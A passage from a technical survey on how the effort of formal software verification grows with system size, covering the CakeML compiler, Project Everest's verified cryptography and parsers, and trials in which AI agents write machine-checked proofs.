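Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe a compiler with 12 intermediate languages. Each has a semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what every program in that language does. The paper's diagram lists 37 transformations, or passes, including parsing and type inference. Grouped by the six main intermediate languages, they are:

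| From | To | Passes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | ClosLang | 9 | Modules, declarations and pattern matching disappear |
| ClosLang | BVL | 6 | Closures (functions stored with the variables they use) become ordinary data |
| BVL | DataLang | 6 | Expressions become sequences of commands |
| DataLang | WordLang | 3 | Numbers and lists become machine words in memory |
| WordLang | StackLang | 7 | Variables move to registers and stack positions |
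| StackLang | LabLang | 4 | The garbage collector becomes ordinary code |
| LabLang | Machine code | 2 | Instructions become bytes |

Using fewer intermediate languages would let more proofs share lemmas. But a language that mixes high-level and low-level features needs more complicated invariants, even if no program contains both kinds at once. The team therefore adds a language when the compiler has removed an important high-level feature or needs a new low-level one.

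### One theorem for each pass

For a pass that translates program p in language A into program p′ in language B, the team usually proves a theorem of this form:

if p satisfies the pass's syntactic conditions and cannot fail in A, then behaviour of p′ in B = behaviour of p in A.

A program's behaviour includes whether it terminates and all its input and output. Failure, such as adding a number to a list, also counts as a behaviour, so if p cannot fail, the equation guarantees that p′ cannot fail either, a condition the next pass requires. A separate theorem shows that source programs accepted by the type checker never fail.

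Joining the proofs of two passes is then simple. If p′ behaves like p, and the next pass turns p′ into a program p″ that behaves like p′, then p″ behaves like p. The proof must also show that p′ meets the next pass's syntactic conditions. Repeating this step along the chain gives the end-to-end theorem that the machine code behaves like the source program or stops early because it runs out of memory. The theorem assumes, among other things, that nothing outside the program changes its memory.

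Like the refinement proofs for seL4, the proof of a single pass relates the states of two programs. It needs at least one case for each kind of expression or command in the language. BVL, for example, has eight kinds of expression.

### Register allocation

Register allocation shows what one of these proofs involves. Programs in WordLang can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the storage slots in which it computes. CakeML has nine available for this purpose on 64-bit Intel-type processors. The pass assigns each variable to a register or, if there are too few, to a position on the stack. Consider this program:

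1. a := input
2. b := a + 1
3. c := a × b
4. return c

For input 3, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. After line 2 the program still needs both a and b, so they must be in different registers. If they shared one, the 4 would overwrite the 3 and the result would be 16. But c can use the same register as a, because the program no longer needs a after line 3.

The team proved three things about this pass:

- Any assignment preserves the program's behaviour if it separates all variables that the program needs at the same time.
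- The allocation algorithm always finds such an assignment.
- The resulting program follows the conventions of the next pass. For example, variable 2n stands for register n if the processor has that many registers.

The algorithm first orders the variables and then chooses a place for each in turn. The second step avoids conflicts whatever the order, so the team did not have to verify how the algorithm chooses the order. The team could therefore verify three increasingly complex versions without repeating the first part of the proof.

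The next pass can rely on the naming conventions without knowing how the allocator chose the registers. To keep the two passes separate, the team reserved two registers for accessing the stack. Tan and colleagues write that this greatly simplified both proofs, but it leaves fewer registers for variables, so the compiler sometimes puts a variable on the stack unnecessarily. Heiser suspects that modular kernels give up performance in exchange for easier proofs, and the reserved registers are a small example of that trade-off in a compiler.

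### The garbage collector

Some facts about memory involve more than one compiler pass. The garbage collector copies everything reachable from the values on the stack and frees the rest, so the order of those values affects where data ends up. Register allocation can change this order, for example by turning a stack frame containing 5, 3 and 2 into one containing 2, 5 and 3. The collector then arranges memory differently, and the states before and after register allocation no longer match.

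The difference doesn't affect what the program computes, but this follows from invariants in the proof of the earlier DataLang-to-WordLang pass, and the proof of register allocation cannot use those invariants. The passes also have to come in this order, because the compiler needs a garbage collector once data occupies real memory, and it allocates registers only after that.

The team solved the problem by adding a sequence of reorderings to the semantics of WordLang, one for each stack frame that the program creates. The theorems on either side then fit together as follows:

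1. The pass from DataLang to WordLang is correct for every sequence of reorderings.
2. For any sequence used with the output of register allocation, some sequence makes the original program behave in the same way.
3. The pass from WordLang to StackLang is correct for the sequence that leaves every frame unchanged.

The team joins the steps by starting with the unchanged order in step 3. Step 2 supplies a matching sequence for the program before register allocation, and step 1 covers that sequence because it covers every sequence. The reorderings do not appear in the end-to-end theorem.

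This dependency complicated several proofs, and the team also had to prove that the sequences for individual functions combine into one for the whole program. But most other passes within WordLang do not rename variables, so their proofs can use the same sequence before and after the pass, and the extra work doesn't recur with every new pass. The collector is also fairly easy to replace, because WordLang treats it as a black box. Students contributed a generational collector, which concentrates on recently created data, through their projects.

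### What the sizes show

The compiler diagram in *A New Verified Compiler Backend for CakeML* (2016) contains about 30 passes and 12 languages. Tan, Myreen and colleagues expected most future extensions to be new passes within the existing languages. The 2019 diagram matches that expectation, with about seven more passes and still 12 languages.

Both papers report a total of approximately 100,000 lines for the entire development. This averages about 3,300 lines per pass in 2016 and 2,700 in 2019, but the decline is not evidence that passes became easier to verify. The 2019 paper is an extended version of the first and repeats the sentence containing the total word for word, so the figure may not be a new count. Passes also range from small clean-ups to register allocation, and the total includes definitions and shared material. Because the total does not separate the compiler's code from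 the proofs, it cannot be used to calculate a ratio of proof to code.

The number of languages is also an uncertain measure of growth. Myreen reported eight in 2021. Merging the five languages between the source language and ClosLang into one would explain the drop from 12 to 8 without any loss of functions.

Neither paper is a scaling study, which would require the lines and working time for each pass at several dates. The lines could be counted, since the CakeML repository keeps versions 1 and 2 as separate branches alongside the current one. Working time would be much harder to reconstruct. Myreen (2019) lists four people for the initial effort from 2012 to 2014, and the slides for a 2016 talk, CakeML (2016), list six main contributors. But the project ran for several years without its own funding, and people worked on it out of interest, so the number of contributors gives little idea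 of the person-years.

### Features that cross many passes

A new optimisation usually needs one new proof, but a new source-language feature can require changes to every language and pass, up to the pass that translates it into something simpler. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of passes, and every pass must handle every feature, the work grows quadratically, like the earlier product of properties and lines.

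CakeML avoids part of this growth by removing high-level features early. Changing how modules work, for example, shouldn't affect register allocation, because the compiler removes modules long before that stage. Low-level operations remain through many more stages, and Tan and colleagues note that the compiler would have to support any new operation on machine words throughout. They therefore added only some of these operations to the source language and expressed others through them. For instance, they used a bitwise "and" with 255 in place of a separate operation for extracting the last 8 bits of a word.

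A design decision about a language in the middle of the compiler can also affect the proof of the last pass. From BVL onwards, any value may be a pointer to code. The garbage collector has to distinguish these from pointers to data, so the team gave every code pointer a final bit of 0 and every data pointer a final bit of 1. As a result, the last pass has to place code at even addresses, which adds a condition to its proof.

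The semantics also create some extra work. They give each program a limited number of steps, so that evaluation always stops, and treat a program as running forever if no limit is high enough for it to finish. Many proofs require the translated program to use at least as many steps as the original. Inlining replaces a function call with the function's body, which would normally save a step, so the compiler inserts a dummy instruction. A later pass removes these instructions, and its proof has to work in the opposite direction from the others.

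### Compiling the compiler

The CakeML compiler can compile itself inside HOL4. This produces a theorem about the compiler's machine code instead of only its definition in the prover. First, a tool translates the definition into a CakeML program and proves that the two agree. HOL4 then evaluates the compiler on this program step by step. In 2019, the first stage took about 9 hours and the second took 24 to 30 hours.

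Each new pass slows self-compilation because it adds code to the compiler and must itself run on all of that code. If all P passes have the same length and take the same time per line, the total time is proportional to P², so going from 30 passes to 37 would add about 52%. This is computing time rather than time people spend writing proofs, but the team had to work to keep it manageable.

Some passes were too slow to run in HOL4. For register allocation, the team ran a copy of the allocator outside the prover and had HOL4 check each result. The team also compiled functions in parallel where possible and stored the encodings of common instructions. The final pass was harder to speed up this way because the length of a jump can depend on code elsewhere in the program.

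### Later additions

Supporting more processors required little new proof in most of the compiler. The team proved the general passes for a range of word sizes and memory formats, then proved separately for each processor that its instructions implement a common set of assembly instructions. The same division into shared and architecture-specific parts helped with seL4. Version 2 initially supported five architectures and later added a sixth, for a small verified processor called Silver.

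Master's and bachelor's students also contributed an optimisation for recursive functions, which suggests that some additions are small enough for a student project. The CakeML publication list also includes work from 2022 on floating-point programs, a new proof for 64-bit Arm, and Kalas, a compiler for programs that describe communication between several participants.

Other languages can reuse the later passes of the CakeML compiler. Pancake is a low-level language for software such as device drivers. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) explains that the Pancake compiler adds two intermediate languages and then joins the CakeML compiler at WordLang. In the 2019 diagram, 13 of the 37 passes come after that point, including register allocation, which has a difficult interaction with the garbage collector. The Pancake team could therefore reuse many existing proofs.

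The CakeML compiler can also be reused at the other end of the chain, by translating a new language into CakeML source code. *Baking for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) describes the start of such a compiler for Dafny. Proving it correct requires a semantics for Dafny's intermediate representation, which was still unfinished. A new language needs its own definition and proof even when the whole CakeML compiler is available.

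These examples show that developers can build on the CakeML proof without starting again. However, the descriptions do not include comparable records of effort, so it is unclear from them whether an addition takes more work now than it would have in 2016.

### CompCert

CompCert, the verified C compiler, uses the same method. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version that translated a large subset of C into PowerPC code. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes ten translations through a chain of 11 languages, from source to assembly, with several optimisations. It reports 50,000 lines of Rocq and 4 person-years of work. The CompCert website now lists support for almost all of C and four processor families.

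Blanchette and colleagues report that CompCert's text is 44% proofs, 21% lemma statements and supporting definitions, and 24% compiler and semantics. The earlier comparison of systems counts 32,000 of 42,000 lines, or 76%, as proof, which is consistent with these figures if it includes everything except the compiler and semantics. CompCert has about 3.2 lines of proof for each line of compiler and semantics by that broader definition, and about 1.8 if only the 44% is counted as proof.

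Applying the broader share to the 2011 total gives about 9,500 lines per person-year, compared with 15,000 for seL4. CompCert's proof was written no faster than seL4's, so its small total effort reflects a shorter proof. The division into passes is a plausible reason the proof is so short for the size of the specification, though the two systems also do very different things.

CakeML's development has twice as many lines as CompCert's and more than twice as many passes, counting CompCert's ten translations and three main optimisations. This is consistent with proof size growing linearly with the number of passes. The evidence is weak because the two teams used different provers and divided their compilers into passes differently, and because CakeML includes a garbage collector and arithmetic on integers of any size.

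### Are compilers unusually easy to divide?

Compilers have an advantage over kernels because every pass has the same main requirement, to preserve the program's behaviour, whereas new kernel features often bring their own invariants. If each pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain, and adding a pass between two others leaves their proofs intact as long as the new pass respects the conventions between them.

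The interfaces also stay the same size as the chain gets longer, because each pass depends only on the semantics of its input and output languages. Those semantics can be large, and statement size may then be a poor predictor of proof size, as in Psi_Calculi, because the theorem for a trivial pass involves nearly as many definitions as the theorem for a hard one. The number of passes and the size of the languages are therefore better predictors of how a compiler's proof grows than the size of the final theorem.

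The advantage shrinks when the goal is to prove more than preservation of behaviour. Tan and colleagues point out that a compiler whose output always ran out of memory immediately would satisfy their end-to-end theorem. To rule this out for particular programs, the CakeML team later defined a semantics that tracks memory use and proved that its bounds hold for the compiled code. Each further property of this kind requires a proof that every pass that could affect it preserves it. If the number of such properties increased with the number of passes, proof effort could again grow quadratically.

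Compilers also need a suitable design before they are easy to divide. Tan and colleagues believe that verifying a compiler designed without regard to proof would take a "prohibitive amount of work". CakeML's first version had a verified design, but it was unsuitable for many optimisations, so the team replaced most of it to get a chain of passes that later contributors could extend. An estimate based only on the effort of adding passes would leave out the work of developing that chain.

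## Case report: Project Everest

Project Everest produced a collection of separate components, unlike CakeML, which is a single program that its developers keep extending. Microsoft Research started the project in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University, to build verified replacements for the software that secures web traffic. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) is a long retrospective by members of the team.

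Secure web connections use a protocol called TLS. In its handshake, the browser and the server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. The record layer then uses the keys to encrypt the data. The handshake and the record layer both depend on cryptographic algorithms and on code that reads and writes messages in exact binary formats.

### The parts and their sizes

The team wrote most of the software in F*, a programming language in which a function's type can include its specification. For each function, F* computes a formula that implies the function meets its specification. F* then gives the known facts and the negation of this formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. If Z3 establishes that no values satisfy all of these, the formula follows from the facts. This makes F* a tool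 for automated verification, although users can also write proof steps for goals that Z3 handles badly.

The main components are:

- HACL*, a library of cryptographic algorithms in Low*, a part of F* that resembles C. A tool called KaRaMeL translates Low* into C.
- Vale, a language for verified assembly code, which the team used where C was too slow.
- EverCrypt, which offers the C and assembly versions through one interface and picks the fastest one that the processor supports.
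- EverParse, which generates code for reading binary messages.
- miTLS, an implementation of TLS, and a record layer for QUIC, a newer protocol related to TLS.

Ahman and colleagues report these sizes:

| Part | Lines people wrote | Code produced | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories | 1.3 million | no total | no total |
| HACL* with Vale code | 245,000 | 135,000 lines of C and assembly | none |
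| HACL*, F* code only | 212,000 | 101,000 lines of C | none |
| Noise*, a family of key exchange protocols | 40,000 | 59 protocols | none |
| EverParse for ASN.1, the format language behind web certificates | 6,700 | OCaml code | two summer internships |
| EverParse for Windows networking | 5,000 | 30,000 lines of C | none |

The line counts for Project Everest do not separate EverCrypt, Vale and the protocol layers from one another, or specifications from proofs. Effort figures are just as scarce. In 2016, 25 researchers and engineers expressed interest in taking part, at different levels of involvement, and many interns and doctoral students joined later, so the headcount cannot be converted into person-years.

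The two HACL* rows follow the same counting rule and give 1.8 and 2.1 lines of source per line of generated code. Ahman and colleagues round this to 2:1 and say it compares well with other projects. Their figure measures something different from seL4's proof-to-code ratio of 19. The source includes specifications and code as well as proofs, which raises the ratio, while the generated code includes many variants of the same algorithm, which lowers it.

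### One proof for many variants

HKDF, an algorithm that derives keys from a secret, shows how the team produced these variants. HKDF can use any of several hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. The team proceeded in three steps:

1. It wrote HKDF with the hash-based part as a parameter, assuming only that whatever fills this place meets its specification.
2. It proved once that HKDF is correct for every such choice.
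3. It supplied a particular verified function. F* inserts that function's code and simplifies the result before KaRaMeL translates it into C, so the generality does not slow the program down.

The main part of HKDF takes about 100 lines, including its proof, and each specialised version adds one line. Ten versions would need about 110 lines, compared with about 1,000 if each were written and proved separately. The hash functions still need their own proofs. The seL4 team saved work in the same way by sharing proofs between processors.

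The saving is greater when an algorithm has several parameters. HPKE, a standard for public-key encryption, combines one of four methods for exchanging a key, one of two for deriving further keys, and one of three for encrypting the data. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations from nine components. A fourth encryption method would add eight combinations but require only one new component proof. (The standard allows all 24, but two of the four key exchange methods are missing from the list of algorithms that HACL* provides.)

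Each specialised version of HPKE takes more than one line of work. F* rearranges the function calls and then verifies the result again. Z3 usually does this automatically. When it failed, the developers had to print the generated program, edit it until F* accepted it as input, repair the proof, and apply the same repair to the generic version.

Noise* uses this method most extensively, with 40,000 lines of generic code and proof for 59 protocols, or about 680 lines per protocol. Compiling the protocols with different choices of algorithm would produce several hundred implementations and more than 3 million lines of C, about 75 for each line of source. Most of the C would be near-copies, and no application needs all of it, so the 680 lines per protocol are a better indication of the effort.

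The team used the same approach for processors that handle 4, 8 or 16 numbers at once, writing the algorithms for an unspecified number. Code that already worked on Intel processors then needed only a new set of basic operations to run on Arm. This approach also reduced maintenance, because a broken proof needed repair in only one place.

### Proving a parser generator

A parser works out what message a sequence of bytes contains. The earlier version of miTLS had a separate handwritten proof for each parser. EverParse replaced these proofs with a library of small parsers and combinators, which are rules for joining parsers.

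In one simple format, a byte gives a length *n* and *n* bytes of text follow. One small parser reads the length and another reads *n* bytes. A combinator runs the first, passes its result to the second and returns both results. The team proved for each combinator that if its parts are correct, so is the combination, which means any parser built from the library is correct without a new proof. The proofs also cover non-malleability, meaning that each message has exactly one valid sequence of bytes. Otherwise, an attacker could alter a message's bytes without changing its meaning.

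At first, a tool translated each format description into combinators, and F* had to check all the resulting code, which was slow. For 3D, a language for describing the formats used in Windows, the team took another route:

1. It wrote an interpreter, a program that takes a format description and some bytes and parses the bytes accordingly.
2. It proved that the interpreter is correct for every format description.
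3. For a particular format, F* carries out in advance all the steps that depend only on the description. What remains is a parser for that one format.

People wrote about 5,000 lines of 3D, including many comments, to describe Windows networking formats, and the generator produced about 30,000 lines of C from them. Each new format adds more 3D and C code but doesn't add to the proof of the interpreter.

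One part of the generator, KaRaMeL, is not verified, and the team found six bugs in its translation or its small standard library that earlier checks had missed. Much of the human work also moved from the proofs to the specifications, and that work grows with the number of formats even if the proof does not. The existing program was often the only description of a Windows format, so the engineers had to read and test the program to discover what it accepted. They did this for more than a hundred kinds of message in four protocols.

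### Joining the parts

Some of the components became parts of larger proofs, and others never did:

| Layer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms | verified in C and assembly, joined in EverCrypt |
| TLS record layer | verified together with the algorithms it uses |
| QUIC record layer | verified, but linked to a Dafny program for the rest of QUIC with only a safety proof |
| TLS handshake | complete program, unfinished proof |
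| Certificates | verified formats, but no C code |
| HTTPS, the web protocol that runs on top of TLS | no attempt |

The algorithms were the easiest parts to join. A C program can call an assembly routine, but the team did not have to support calls in the other direction. An early tool generated connecting code for each assembly routine, and F* checked each piece. The team later replaced this tool with one generic connection, which they proved once. EverCrypt gives programs the same interface for every algorithm of a given kind, so their proofs do not include the details of individual algorithms.

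Memory caused more trouble. A Low* function states which memory it may change, and Z3 has to work out which other data stay the same. If the proof has to state that each pair of memory pieces does not overlap, the number of facts grows quadratically with the number of pieces. Low* worked well for algorithms on a few arrays, but Ahman and colleagues report that it "scaled poorly to data structures with many pointers". One team member needed more than six months to verify a library for doubly linked lists. The team then developed Steel, which uses separation logic to avoid stating these facts pair by pair, but by then it had so much Low* code that it judged porting all of it too laborious.

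One assembly routine provides a rare measurement of how much proof effort increases when code mixes several tasks. The routine implements AES-GCM, the method that encrypts most secure web traffic. The fastest version in OpenSSL, a widely used unverified library, mixes the instructions for encryption, authentication and fetching memory, and encrypts 12 blocks ahead of the authentication. Verifying that version as written took considerable effort, including two days in which one author was convinced that it contained an error. The team later wrote a clean version that kept the tasks separate and automatically transformed it into the fast one, using steps they had proved to preserve the program's behaviour. This approach needed a third as many lines of proof, not counting the one-time proof of the transformation steps.

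The handshake was the hardest part to integrate. The team wanted to prove the cryptographic security of the low-level code in a single step. This required understanding the TLS standard, the program, the proof techniques of F* and the cryptographic argument, and nobody on the team was an expert in all four. The protocol was also hard to divide, because TLS 1.3 includes some of the information that identifies a connection only when it derives the final keys. Several connections could therefore share internal keys, so a proof cannot simply treat each connection separately.

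The team completed a paper proof of the handshake's key derivation but never connected it to the code. Ahman and colleagues now think an intermediate model, more abstract than the program, might have helped.

### Solver instability

A proof is unstable if Z3 can no longer find it after a harmless change, such as renaming a variable. The developer then has to repair the proof even though the statement it proves is still true. According to *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026), many large industrial projects have had this problem, including some at Microsoft and Amazon.

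Ahman and colleagues cite studies by Zhou and colleagues that found 2% to 5% of proofs unstable in various projects, including some in F*. Far fewer proofs fail in a normal Everest build. With 600,000 proof obligations, even a 0.001% failure rate would mean six unexplained failures per build, and the team sees fewer than that. The two observations are compatible because an unstable proof is one that some harmless change could break, and a given build may not include such a change. The developers had also spent years stabilising the older proofs. New proofs fail more often, and one developer's change can break another's proof.

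One cause is the number of facts F* sends with each query. By default, F* used to include every definition that the current module depended on, directly or indirectly, which could be hundreds of thousands. If each of *n* equal modules depends on all the earlier ones, the total number of facts sent across all queries grows with *n*², even if every function is as simple as the first. F* now removes facts that have no chain of definitions linking them to the goal, which keeps the total close to linear if each goal needs only a limited number of facts. Ahman and colleagues report significant improvements in speed and stability but don't quantify them.

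*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) directly measured how instability changed with the number of facts available to the solver in four projects written in another tool, Verus. Instability increased slightly with more facts in most of the projects but decreased in one. In the key-value store IronKV, the number of unstable queries rose from 0 to 1 out of 363. These effects are small, but Verus programs tend to be more stable than those of similar tools, according to the paper.

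The median Everest query takes 17 milliseconds on a recent computer. Of the about 66,000 queries in a build, roughly 500 (0.74%) take more than a second, and these account for half of the solver's time. These figures come from a build that reuses records of which facts each earlier proof needed. When F* works without those records, the slowest 1% of queries take 77% of the solver's time instead of 55%. Developers say that the slow proofs also break most often, so the work of repairing proofs probably depends more on the number of slow queries than on the total size of the project.

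The proof of the HACL* interface for feeding data into algorithms piece by piece produced queries that were hard for Z3. It had to track changing memory, temporary storage, a key, a partly filled buffer and the user's data all at once, and it kept breaking. The team eventually rewrote almost all of it, spelling out the steps they had previously left Z3 to find.

Changes to the tools affected the whole project at once. HACL* stayed on an old version of F* in 2017 and 2018, and updating it took nearly a year. Partly because of instability, F* stayed on a 2019 version of Z3 until the team began to upgrade in 2024.

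### Deployments and later work

Companies and open-source projects adopted the components one at a time. Developers can copy the files for one HACL* algorithm without taking the rest. Firefox's cryptographic library contains about 17 algorithms from HACL*, Python uses a large part of HACL*, and the Linux kernel uses EverCrypt's code for Curve25519 key exchange. Since 2021, EverParse code has checked the headers of every network message in the system that connects virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

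Adoption sometimes required new proof work. Python, for example, needed code that can cope with running out of memory, so the team had to revise both programs and proofs. No one outside the project uses EverCrypt's automatic choice of the fastest version so far, because most other projects already have their own way of choosing.

Bert13, a new implementation in Rust, is the successor to the unfinished TLS proof. Its developers translate the program into several proof tools and use each for different properties. They also turned the Everest team's pen-and-paper proof about key derivation into a machine-checked one. Ahman and colleagues consider Bert13 the verified TLS 1.3 that Everest had aimed for, although it still lacks a single theorem covering the security of the whole protocol.

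KaRaMeL can now translate HACL* into Rust, and Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust. The SymCrypt developers verify the code with Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean and other provers. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) combines the same tools.

### Does the cost grow linearly?

The claim that verification effort in Everest grew almost linearly with size is an inference from the sizes of the components and how little they depend on one another. No source on Everest shows this, because none gives comparable effort figures for the components.

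Swamy's *Programming with Proofs for High-assurance Software* (2020) and Microsoft's blog post *Project Everest* both give 600,000 lines of code and proof for the whole project. The retrospective and its draft, *Project Everest* (2025), both give 1.3 million. If the counts are comparable, the total roughly doubled in under five years, but nobody reports how much work went into each half, so this growth does not settle how effort scales with size.

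The inference is reasonable for the cryptographic library. A hash function and a signature algorithm may use the same verified code for integers and arrays, but neither can break an invariant of the other. Adding an algorithm leaves the existing proofs intact, so the effort to verify it should depend mainly on that algorithm. For the same reason, the size of HACL* is little guide to the effort needed for large systems whose parts interact. Its 101,000 lines of C are more than ten times the size of the seL4 kernel, but they consist of many small programs, and no proof has to cover them all together.

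Verification took more effort where parts interacted, as in linked data structures, the piecewise interface and the interleaved AES-GCM code. The handshake also fits this pattern, but it involved a harder kind of theorem too, and the pandemic and changing priorities disrupted the work.

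## Trials in which AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now write proofs for interactive theorem provers, and the prover checks each one exactly as it would check a person's. This could make verification cheaper at every size, or it could change how fast the cost grows. If verifying a specification of size S costs aSᵖ, then cutting a by some factor lets the same budget cover a larger specification:

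| Fall in cost | Larger by, if *p* = 1 | Larger by, if *p* = 1.5 | Larger by, if *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 100 | 22 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | 464 | 100 |

A hundredfold fall in cost therefore buys a specification a hundred times larger under linear growth, but only ten times larger under quadratic growth.

AI could also need less effort than people on small systems but lose that advantage on large ones. Suppose people need S² units of effort to verify a system of size S, and an AI needs 0.01 × S^2.5. The AI then needs a tenth as much effort as people at size 100, and the same amount at size 10,000.

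If an AI system reduces *d*, the effort per line of proof in the formula derived from the seL4 records, total effort still grows with the square of specification size. The exponent changes only if *d* depends on the size of the system, or if AI systems find designs and invariants that make the proof grow more slowly.

### What the AI system starts with

The trials set AI systems three different tasks:

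- Re-proving a known lemma. The system gets the exact statement and every earlier lemma, and has to find a proof that somebody has found before.
- Porting or adapting a finished proof. The system gets a complete proof in another prover, or about a similar program, and has to rebuild it.
- Verifying a new system. Nobody has found the invariants yet, or divided the argument into lemmas.

Most of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof went into invariants, including the work of discovering which ones the kernel needed. Most published trials have AI systems re-prove known lemmas, which leaves out this discovery work.

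### Re-proving known lemmas

The largest such trial used Iris, a Rocq library for separation logic that many other verification projects build on. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and had Claude Code, a general programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7, write new ones. The agent had no access to the internet or to earlier versions of the files. After each attempt, their tool Aria ran Rocq and returned the line that failed and what remained to be proved there. The agent could retry up to 30 times.

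The agent proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. The campaign took about 380 hours of model time, or 5.4 minutes per lemma, and nobody intervened once it had started. The agent also proved all 217 target lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that the new proofs differ from the old ones, apart from trivial one-line proofs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a better control in *RAIN*. They tested their agent, RAIN, on a project first uploaded in May 2026, using a model released that April. It proved 98 of 100 lemmas at least once in ten attempts, and 93% of single attempts succeeded. These results are slightly better than those on older projects, so memory of the original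 proofs probably doesn't explain the high success rates.

RAIN is a specialised agent for Rocq. When a proof fails, it shows the model the goal and assumptions at that point and collects errors from several branches of the proof at once. Zhou and colleagues compared it with general programming agents on 100 lemmas drawn at random from open-source projects:

| Model | Agent | Successful attempts | Average cost per attempt |
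|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | RAIN | 89.8% | $0.014 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | $0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 92.7% | $0.515 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | $0.622 |

The costs cover only lemmas that both agents in a pair proved at least once, so they leave out the hardest ones. The choice of agent and the choice of model both change the constant factor in the cost, but the model matters much more. With DeepSeek, the specialised agent halves the cost, so under quadratic growth the same budget would cover a specification 1.4 times as large. RAIN costs about 36 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with DeepSeek, and its success rate is three percentage points higher. Under quadratic growth, a 36-fold difference in cost corresponds to a sixfold difference in specification size.

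*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested much weaker models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, on lemmas from seL4. PROMISE builds a proof a step or two at a time. It looks up earlier proofs that passed through a similar goal, gives them to the model as examples, runs the model's suggestions in Isabelle and continues from the most promising results. Its largest gain over an earlier method was 26 percentage points, or 186%, which implies a rise from about 14% to 40%.

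Ahn and colleagues argue that large verification projects are hard for AI systems because each lemma depends on long chains of others, spread over many files. They note that earlier methods often proved fewer than 30% of mid-level lemmas in seL4 and in a verified file system. The argument is plausible for systems that have to pick the right lemma out of tens of thousands, but Aria's results on Iris suggest that a stronger model with access to the whole project can often find the lemmas it needs.

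A large project also contains more proofs to imitate. For example, PROMISE proved a lemma stating that a call to the seL4 kernel preserves the kernel's invariants. The example it retrieved had the same wording and the same two-line proof, but was for a slightly different version of the specification. Two lines suffice because earlier lemmas had already dealt with the individual operations, so an AI system that re-proves this lemma has done almost none of the work of establishing that the invariants hold.

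### Success and cost against proof length

RAIN succeeded in 95.7% of attempts on the 89 lemmas whose human proofs had up to 30 steps, but in only 51.8% on the 11 with longer proofs. It tried each of those 11 lemmas ten times and failed in 53 of the 110 attempts. Twenty of those failures were on two lemmas that it never proved. Both come from a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, written in a compact style that Zhou and colleagues believe the model handles badly. RAIN proved all five lemmas whose human proofs had more than 50 steps at least once. With so few long proofs, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of style.

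The fall is steeper for a prover that works step by step. Zhou and colleagues cite one for seL4 that proved 77% of lemmas overall but only about 20% of the 393 with human proofs of more than 10 lines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) appears to describe the same prover, in which a language model proposes each step, fixed rules repair common mistakes in it, and Isabelle carries it out. Longer proofs are harder for this method because each added step can fail. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the prover never backtracks, a 10-step proof succeeds 60% of the time and a 50-step proof only 8%, so the number of attempts needed would grow exponentially with length. Real provers do backtrack, and agents such as RAIN and Claude Code are less sensitive to length because they can rewrite the whole proof after an error.

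The length at which proofs become difficult also depends on the model. Kan and colleagues gave the same 40 lemmas with short proofs to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Kimi K2.6, an open model. Both proved all 40, although Kimi took about seven times as long. In the wider library, Kimi often failed on proofs of more than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines.

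Splitting a long proof into smaller lemmas might avoid the problem. Part of Iris is divided into 49 lemmas in Rocq and 72 smaller ones in the unfinished Lean version. Aria proved 76% of the Rocq lemmas and 90% of the Lean lemmas at the first attempt, taking an average of 149 seconds per lemma in Rocq and 97 in Lean. Kan and colleagues recommend smaller lemmas for this reason. But these averages imply totals of 2.0 hours for the Rocq lemmas and 1.9 for the Lean ones, so splitting the proofs saved little time overall. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of splitting from that of changing the prover.

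The lengths in these trials are for individual proofs, while the lemma statistics give cumulative proof sizes. If a larger system needs more lemmas with proofs of the same length, the work per lemma stays the same and the AI system's total work grows in proportion to total proof size. It would grow faster if larger systems also needed longer individual proofs. People can limit that growth by adding intermediate lemmas, but in the re-proving trials the people who wrote the library had already chosen the lemmas.

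### Adapting a proof to a new compiler pass

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to verify a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The pass gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Human experts had spent several months on the proof of a related pass, and the AI system used that proof as a template.

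The AI system wrote 7,783 lines of proof in five days, during which it was actively running for about 63 hours. The report's text also gives a figure of about 6,000 lines. Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts. Most of them assigned the next task or told the system to continue, but a few supplied the idea for a difficult case. She wrote no proofs apart from correcting two commands near the end. The result is weaker than the template in one respect, because it covers only programs that terminate.

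The earlier proof seems to have been important as a template. Paraskevopoulou first asked the system to finish an abandoned partial proof of 1,200 lines, but it kept repeating similar failed attempts. It succeeded after she started again and told it to follow the template's structure.

The logs allow a rough comparison of machine work with proof length, using the number of times the system ran Rocq on each part:

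| Part of the proof | Lines | Runs of Rocq | Runs per thousand lines | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pass preserves a program's meaning | 4,755 | 515 | 108 | 59 |
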